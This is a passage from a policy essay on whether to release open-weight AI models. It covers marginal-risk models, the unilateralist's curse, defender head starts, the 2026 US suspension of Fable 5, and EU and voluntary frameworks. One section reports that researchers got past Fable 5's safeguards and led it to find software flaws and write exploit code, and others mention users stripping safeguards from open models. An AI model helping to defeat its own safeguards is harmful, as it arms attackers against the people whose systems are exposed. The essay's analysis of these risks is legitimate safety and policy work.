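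Whether release is a good idea depends on these figures and on what each group does with the capability. Suppose a full unit of capability prevents 10 units of harm in defenders' hands, and causes 8 in the hands of sophisticated attackers and 1 in the hands of opportunists. Release then prevents about 5 units of harm (10 × 0.50) and causes about 4.1 (8 × 0.39 + 1 × 1). If opportunists cause 2 units instead of 1, the harm caused rises to about 5.1, slightly more than release prevents.

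The result also depends on how useful the model is to each side. In Commey's main example, the model is slightly more useful to attackers (1.10) than to defenders (0.95). This removes most of the defenders' advantage, so release adds 0.43 for attackers and 0.47 for defenders.

Commey then compared four policies: keeping the model under the company's control, giving it to selected defenders before releasing it, releasing it with removable safeguards, and releasing it with almost none. Across 2,048 combinations of input values, release with safeguards was best in 44 percent, defenders first in 31 percent, control in 18 percent and release with almost no safeguards in 7 percent. These percentages depend on which values Commey considered, so they are not probabilities. When Commey widened the ranges of input values, control was best in 32 percent of cases and release with safeguards in 33 percent.

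Safeguards help even though experts can remove them, because opportunists gain most from a release and many of them will not bother. This benefit shrinks if someone posts a copy without safeguards for opportunists to download, as has happened with several open models.

The model treats each group's search for a substitute as independent, so it leaves out events that supply every group at once. AISI's figures suggest that such events are common, since another company's open release gives every group much the same ability on the same day. If such a release is likely within months, opportunists will not have to wait long either, and withholding one AI model achieves less against them than the table suggests.

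Access in the model is also all or nothing, but real AI models are often hard to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, so most people who can download it cannot run it at home, although they may be able to rent the computing power. Having an AI model also does not by itself make defenders safer, because they still have to find a flaw, repair it and persuade everyone to install the repair. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long real attackers and defenders take to find a substitute. The rates of 0.95 and 0.70 are therefore illustrations rather than estimates.

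Commey's model is least suited to mass harm. Commey enters the cost of a catastrophe as a single assumed figure, so the model cannot help anyone decide how large that figure should be. The model also discounts the future at 35 percent a year, so harm ten years from now counts for only about 3 percent of the same harm today. That rate is reasonable for a commercial product but very lenient for weights that people can copy forever. A separate penalty for irreversibility is meant to make up for this, but its size is also assumed.

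### Small increases that add up

The most serious objection to marginal risk as a test is that it applies to one release at a time. Bengio and colleagues point out that the total risk can grow substantially even if each release adds an acceptable amount. If every release raises the risk by 5 percent of its current level, and the test permits each increase, the risk doubles after about 14 releases (1.05^14 ≈ 1.98) and is more than eleven times as high after 50.

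Each new open model becomes the baseline for judging the next, so each release makes the following one look safer. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an example from November. To judge Beam's marginal risk, the company ran a small trial of whether novices could plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus better with Beam than with Kimi K3, which had been public for about four months. Novices with Beam scored lower, although Reflection acknowledges that the difference was not statistically significant. A result like this supports releasing Beam however much Kimi K3 helps, and if Kimi K3 were extremely dangerous, the same comparison would make Beam look even safer.

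No one could realistically detect a 5 percent increase in novices' success rate. The 2025 laboratory trial took eight weeks and 153 people, and could not distinguish a doubling from no effect. If 6.6 percent of novices succeed without a new model, a trial would need about 90,000 people in each group to be reasonably sure of detecting a 5 percent improvement. Fourteen developers in a row may therefore each truthfully report that their model adds no measurable risk, even if each model raises the success rate by 5 percent and together they nearly double it.

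Developers could compare each model with what was available on a fixed date instead of with the latest rival, or refuse to release anything above an absolute level of danger. OpenAI took something like the second approach with gpt-oss when it checked for High capability as well as for marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues recommended considering both for this reason, and warned that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at the same pace.

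An absolute limit is also open to the replaceability defence, on a larger scale. If other developers will exceed the limit anyway, a developer that respects it gives up the benefits of release and prevents little harm. Risk also does not always build up across releases, because a release adds none if it only matches what is already available, and defences may improve between releases. But someone has to track the total risk, and the marginal test does not make anyone responsible for this.

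### A release cannot be undone

Mistakes in these measurements matter more because a developer cannot recall the weights after publishing them. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep it or post it elsewhere. Companies that build products on an open model also inherit its flaws and may never install a corrected version.

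Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the tests before release missed a dangerous ability, which would cause 100 expected deaths a year for as long as people could use it. If the model is hosted and researchers discover the problem after a year, the company can withdraw it, and the expected loss is 10 lives. If the weights are public and remain dangerous for five years, the expected loss is 50 lives. Open release would have to save at least 40 more lives than hosted access to make up the difference.

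A released model can also become more dangerous as people find better ways to use it, for instance by connecting it to other software. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that attackers might get more out of gpt-oss than they had themselves. Before release, testers therefore have to anticipate the improvements other people may make over several years.

The danger from a released model sometimes fades. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and published the weights 264 days after announcing the model. Few people worry about GPT-2 today, since better models are widely available. Old hacking models may also become harmless as people fix the software flaws those models can find. But a model that helps someone make a pathogen remains dangerous for as long as people lack immunity to that pathogen.

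### Giving defenders the model first

Some developers seek a middle way between secrecy and release by giving defenders a powerful model first. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking abilities, and offered it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. James Zhang cites this as an example of a company restricting a model after it crossed a high threshold of danger. Software companies have long done something similar, keeping newly discovered flaws secret for a while so that they can repair them first.

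Commey's model includes a formula for the chance that this works. If defenders put their protections in place at a rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance that defenders finish before either the attackers or the public get the model is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With Commey's main figures, defenders take just under five months on average (μ = 2.5) and attackers just over a year (λ = 0.95). A one-year head start then succeeds about 70 percent of the time, and a six-month head start about 60 percent. If defenders took two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start would succeed only about 11 percent of the time, and a longer one would barely improve the odds.

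Anthropic cannot choose how long its head start lasts, because it ends when another company publishes a model that is as good. If the lag that AISI measured had held for Mythos, open models would have caught up between August and November 2026, although AISI expressly declined to predict this. Defenders who count on a fixed date could therefore run out of time without warning. Commey would tie the public release to what defenders have achieved, such as tested repairs and protected systems, rather than to a date.

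Somebody also has to choose the defenders, and when governments considered sharing the bird flu methods only with trusted recipients, they could not find a workable way to do it. Choosing is easier for software, because a fairly small number of organisations maintain the most widely used programs. But a small hospital will not be among them. It depends on someone else to repair its software and on its own staff to install the repair. Each published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, so places that are slow to install it may be in more danger than before.

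A head start helps defenders most when the defence is quick to finish and easy to copy. In biology, the head start would have to last long enough to develop a vaccine and distribute it to most of the world. Even the COVID-19 vaccines, the fastest ever made, took almost a year to get their first approvals and much longer to reach people in poor countries. Open models are less than a year behind closed ones, so defenders in biology would need a far longer head start than any developer can currently give them.

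## Who may decide what is released?

Anthropic could keep its Mythos model from the public, but it could not stop another company from publishing one just as good. When several people hold the same dangerous thing and any of them can release it, whoever is most optimistic about releasing it decides for everyone. So people who agree about the size of a risk may still disagree about who should judge it.

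### One approval is enough

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) called this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, every judge wants what is best for everyone, and estimates the value of a release with a random error that is equally likely to make the estimate too low or too high.

Suppose that releasing an AI model would do one unit of net harm, and that each judge's error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. A judge approves the release only by overestimating its value by more than one unit, which happens about 16 percent of the time. If five independent judges can each release the model, at least one approves it about 58 percent of the time (1 − 0.84^5). With ten equally careful judges, the figure is about 82 percent, about five times the rate for a single judge.

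The result differs greatly when the same five judges follow a different rule. The table compares a release whose true effect is one unit of harm with one whose true effect is one unit of benefit.

| Rule for five judges | Harmful release goes ahead | Useful release goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one judge may release | 58% | Almost always |
| One judge, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |
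| The judges average their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Any one judge may veto | Almost never | 42% |

Giving every reviewer a veto creates the opposite problem to the unilateralist's curse, because the most pessimistic reviewer decides. In this example, it would stop more than half of the useful releases. Bostrom and colleagues cite the UN Security Council as a similar case, since any of its five permanent members can block a resolution.

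Their clearest historical case is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have brought them there before 1859, when a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a few for hunting. He expected little harm, but the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

### Correcting for the curse

The simplest remedy is for the judges to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. But they may not know who the other judges are, and when the dispute is about releasing dangerous information, sharing their evidence may itself release it.

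A judge can also correct for the curse without consulting the others. Someone who wants to release a model should ask why nobody else has done so, since the most likely reason may be that their own estimate is too high. Experienced auction bidders reason this way because the winner has often overpaid. Under one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four judges should act only if the release looks at least one unit better than doing nothing. The harmful release would then go ahead about 9 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, and the useful one about 94 percent of the time.

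Few real decisions come with numbers like these, so they also suggest that people keep their own opinion but defer to the group when they act. A person might follow existing laws and customs, or hold a vote among everyone able to act. If the others are out of reach, the person could choose to act only if a majority would probably approve. American biologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused experiments that combined genes from different organisms until a conference the next year agreed on safety guidelines.

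Deferring to a group can also suppress good acts. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, and that people may remember successful lone acts better than failed ones. They concede that the unilateralist's curse may have done some good when scholars deferred too much to authority, but they think this defence is weaker now that scientists gain so much from originality.

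Ellsberg's case also differs from their model because the officials who would have outvoted him worked for the government whose failures the documents exposed, so their votes would have been biased estimates. No reader could have used the documents to kill large numbers of people, either. His example is a good reason not to let officials vote on whether to hide their own mistakes, but it gives little support for letting any virologist publish any method.

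Companies pose a similar difficulty for the model. Suppose that five companies each overestimate the value of a release by half a unit because they hope to profit from it. The chance that at least one publishes the harmful AI model rises from 58 to 84 percent. A majority vote among them would approve it 17 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent if they were unbiased. Voting corrects random errors but not a bias that the voters share. The companies may also make similar errors because they rely on the same tests, which would make a vote even less useful.

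### From the individual scientist to the state

If the people who hold a dangerous result have an interest in publishing it, someone else may have to decide whether to release it. *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (Miller and Selgelid, 2007) compares five ways of dividing decisions about dual-use biology.

| Option | Who decides on experiments | Who decides on publication | For | Against |
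|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual autonomy | The scientist | Scientists and editors | Gives science the most freedom | Scientists gain from publishing and lack secret security information |
| Institutional control | A local biosafety committee | Scientists and editors | Adds rules on physical safety at little cost to freedom | Training is voluntary, and nobody licenses technology or vets staff |
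| Institutional and governmental control | A local committee, with compulsory licences, vetting and training | Scientists and editors | Much better security, while publication stays free | Pressure to publish remains, and committees still lack secret information |
| Independent authority | Local committees, with hard cases going to a national panel | The same committees and panel | The panel combines scientific, security and ethical expertise | Less freedom, more expense, and scientists may avoid important fields |
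| Governmental control | The government | The government | Officials have the most security information and a duty to protect the public | Officials may overvalue security, seek more control or hide work of their own |

Miller and Selgelid rejected individual autonomy partly because of the mousepox paper. The paper's danger depended on whether terrorists could obtain smallpox, perhaps from old Soviet stocks, and the details were secret, so neither the virologists nor their editors could have known them. Miller and Selgelid rejected institutional control because it was too weak, and governmental control because the two remaining options could provide security with less loss of freedom. They left the choice between those two open until someone had worked out both in detail.

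Under both kinds of institutional control, Miller and Selgelid would let companies decide for themselves which research to do and what to publish. They were thinking mainly of universities, but companies build nearly all of the most capable AI models, so under either option each developer would decide whether to release its own models. This is a reason to prefer an independent authority for AI, though many of the people qualified to sit on one work for the developers.

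### June 2026: a government suspends two models

The United States came close to governmental control of model releases in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either version, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

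The government's letter did not explain the danger in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later learned that officials were reacting to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws in its tests. If so, the marginal risk was small, though Anthropic was testing its own product.

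The order also took the model away from defenders. Researchers and executives from Adobe, Nvidia, Zoom and elsewhere called the order "dangerous" in a public letter, according to The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban* (2026). On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls completely.

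In return, Anthropic agreed to give officials early access to its most capable future models, work with them on release standards and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement, Cybersecurity News (2026) reported. Anthropic also trained a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but refuses harmless requests from programmers more often.

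This episode confirms several of Miller and Selgelid's worries about governmental control. Officials acted on a danger they did not explain and paid too little attention to the people the order would hurt. They also began choosing who could use a commercial product. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

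Still, if the Amazon report had revealed a serious danger, the order would have stopped most access within hours. No independent panel could have moved that fast without emergency powers. The order could work so quickly only because Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled the servers that held the weights. That control also made the mistake easy to correct, and defenders lost the public model for less than three weeks. Officials who discover a danger in an open-weight model have no comparable order to give.

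Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Such a process would have been better for everyone than an unexplained letter on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want one. Bove (2026) noted in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the risk of another sudden shutdown could have hurt the company's plans to list on the stock market.

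### July 2026: the dispute over Chinese open models

The next dispute began in mid-July, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. Independent rankings put K3 close to the best American models. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one, Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.

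Officials considered a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta objected, and the administration turned instead to making American models more competitive.

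Their public case was the open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which warned against "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, signed later. The signatories wanted targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying through distillation, but opposed sweeping limits on the technique itself.

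Both sides stood to make money from the policies they recommended. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, so they lose customers when companies can download a model that is nearly as good, and both were planning stock market listings at the time. On the other side, Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out computing power to people who use them. The critics include David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, who warned that safety rules could keep smaller competitors out, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

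The Chinese companies have an interest too. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes a product director at Z.ai who said that being open was necessary "for people to use our models". Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the New York Times that the dispute was mostly about money and market power.

Padilla is probably right about the motives, but a company can have a selfish reason for a sound argument. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Anthropic would have to pass the same tests, but an open developer would find them harder because users can remove its models' safeguards. This would give Anthropic a commercial advantage, but it also reflects a real difference in risk.

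The accusation of distillation, on the other hand, had little to do with danger. If Moonshot copied Fable's answers, it may have wronged Anthropic, but an equally capable model trained honestly would be just as useful to an attacker. Uren also cites two specialists, one of them at OpenAI, who doubt that distillation explains Kimi K3's quality. Restrictions meant to punish copying would therefore have been a poor way to prevent mass harm, even if they had covered the same models.

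### August 2026 and after

In August the US government left open-weight models out of its pre-release review of new AI models. A commentator in the online magazine Tech Policy Press agreed with the July campaign that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argued that this was no reason to exempt them. The commentator said developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

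The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, because the government now examines the models it could still stop later and skips those it could not. In Miller and Selgelid's terms, it has moved towards governmental control of closed models and left open models to the autonomy of their developers.

The best argument for the exemption is competition. American developers would have to wait for reviewers while Chinese models arrived without any review, and small developers might be unable to afford the delay. But the government could address the second concern by reviewing only the most capable models, which small developers seldom build.

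The United States appears not to have banned open-weight models as of early December 2026. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) supports export controls only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Moonshot, a company in Beijing, made one of the autumn's more important safety decisions when it chose to remove material about cyberattacks from its training data, and no American official had a say in it.

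### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act explicitly covers open models. Since August 2025, it has applied to general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Developers must write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. They are exempt from the documentation requirement if they release the model under a free and open licence and publish its weights and a description of how it is built, but they must still meet the copyright and training-data rules.

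This exemption does not apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk if training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, though a developer can try to show that its model is an exception. Developers of these models, open or closed, must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines since August 2026.

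The threshold keeps the burden off most open developers, which is sensible because open models differ so much. *Beyond the Binary* points out that some of the ten most downloaded text generators were about 400 times larger than others. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A developer could stay below the threshold and still produce a model that is good at virology, and the Commission would then have to notice the model and designate it individually.

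Several of the duties also make less sense once the weights are public. There is no point in protecting the weights from theft when anyone may download them, and developers seldom learn about incidents on other people's computers. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but the company cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which helps developers comply, partly allows for this. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code stresses safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that use the model.

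### Between a ban and free release

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wrote *Beyond the Binary* in July 2025 and reissued it in February 2026. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a tiered system in which a model's assessed risk determines how openly it may be released. Developers would publish the weights of an advanced model only when credible evidence showed that they could control the risks. Specialised institutes would assess the models and set the safety thresholds, while governments would enforce the rules and prepare society for misuse.

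The think tank observes that a model one company considers too dangerous to publish can come out from another company with hardly any testing. This is the unilateralist's curse in practice, and a threshold that applied to everyone would help to prevent it. The proposal also puts the burden of proof on the developer. That could amount to a ban if "credible evidence" meant proof that no user can remove the safeguards, because no developer can prove that today. The same three researchers, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, are more hopeful in a shorter article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, where they argue that technical safeguards, new standards and a better-prepared society could make open models safer.

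The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* of November 2026 has a different starting point because Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2 and publishes open models, is one of its two creators. The other, Concordia AI, works on AI safety. The framework covers only models whose dangerous abilities are close to the most advanced in the world. It sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes, such as serious help with biological threats, and "yellow lines" that give early warning.

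A developer judges how close a model is to these lines by considering where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could cope. The framework's main rule is that an open model needs a wider safety margin than a closed model with the same abilities, because its developer cannot add protections after release. The rule has some credibility because Z.ai has accepted a stricter standard for its own kind of product than for its competitors'. However, nobody can compel a developer to follow the framework, and the developer applies it to its own models, so it is closer to individual autonomy than to oversight by an independent authority.

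Mill accepted a register of poisons because it hindered murderers without materially hindering honest buyers. Neither extreme policy on AI passes that test, because a ban on open weights would hinder hospitals, translators and security teams along with criminals, and free release would not hinder criminals.

Testing only the most capable models comes much closer to Mill's register. Nearly all users could still download nearly all models, and a few large developers would have to wait some weeks. The tests hardly affect lawful use of a model that passes, but they effectively ban one that fails, and honest users then lose something of value. To justify that loss, defenders of the tests need a stronger argument than the comparison with Mill's register. They need to argue that the expected harm exceeds the added value of open access over hosted access.

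Hosted access is the closest modern equivalent of the poison register, since the company can record who asked for what. Anthropic keeps customers' data on Fable 5 for 30 days for this purpose. But hosted access hinders lawful users more than Mill's register did, as Hugging Face's engineers found in July, and the filter Anthropic added in June blocks more harmless work than the previous one. Verified access for security professionals would reduce this problem, though someone would have to decide who qualifies.

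Tiered release would therefore meet Mill's test better than the November framework if regulators enforced it, because a voluntary rule cannot stop a developer who ignores it. Without enforcement, the two would have much the same effect.

### What one country can achieve

Any of these rules would have the same weakness as the voluntary ones if only one country adopted it. Bostrom and colleagues warned that deferring to national laws can shift the unilateralist's curse to the level of countries, so that the most permissive country decides for the rest. On their figures, if one of five countries withdrew from the race to publish a harmful model, the chance that somebody published it would fall only from 58 to 50 percent. If one of ten withdrew, it would fall from 82 to 79 percent.

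A commentator in Just Security expects that an American ban on American open models would not slow China's progress, and that universities, start-ups and governments around the world would build on Chinese models instead. A ban on using Chinese models in the United States would be worse by Mill's test, because law-abiding companies would stop using them while criminals would download copies elsewhere.

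One country's restriction can still help when that country is ahead. If only American developers can build a model with a new ability, keeping its weights private gives defenders a head start of probably only months. A restriction also helps if it applies to something hard to copy, such as the powerful chips that Amodei wants to keep from authoritarian governments.

Uren reports that the Chinese government is considering export restrictions on its own open models. It has reason to worry, because a model that lets anyone break into computers also lets people in China do so. If both governments acted, a harmful release would be much less likely, since few countries can train the most capable models. Suppose that only three could, and that each had an independent 16 percent chance of allowing a harmful release. The chance that at least one allowed it would be about 40 percent. If two of them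 agreed to hold such models back, the chance would fall to 16 percent, though it would rise again once a fourth country could train them.
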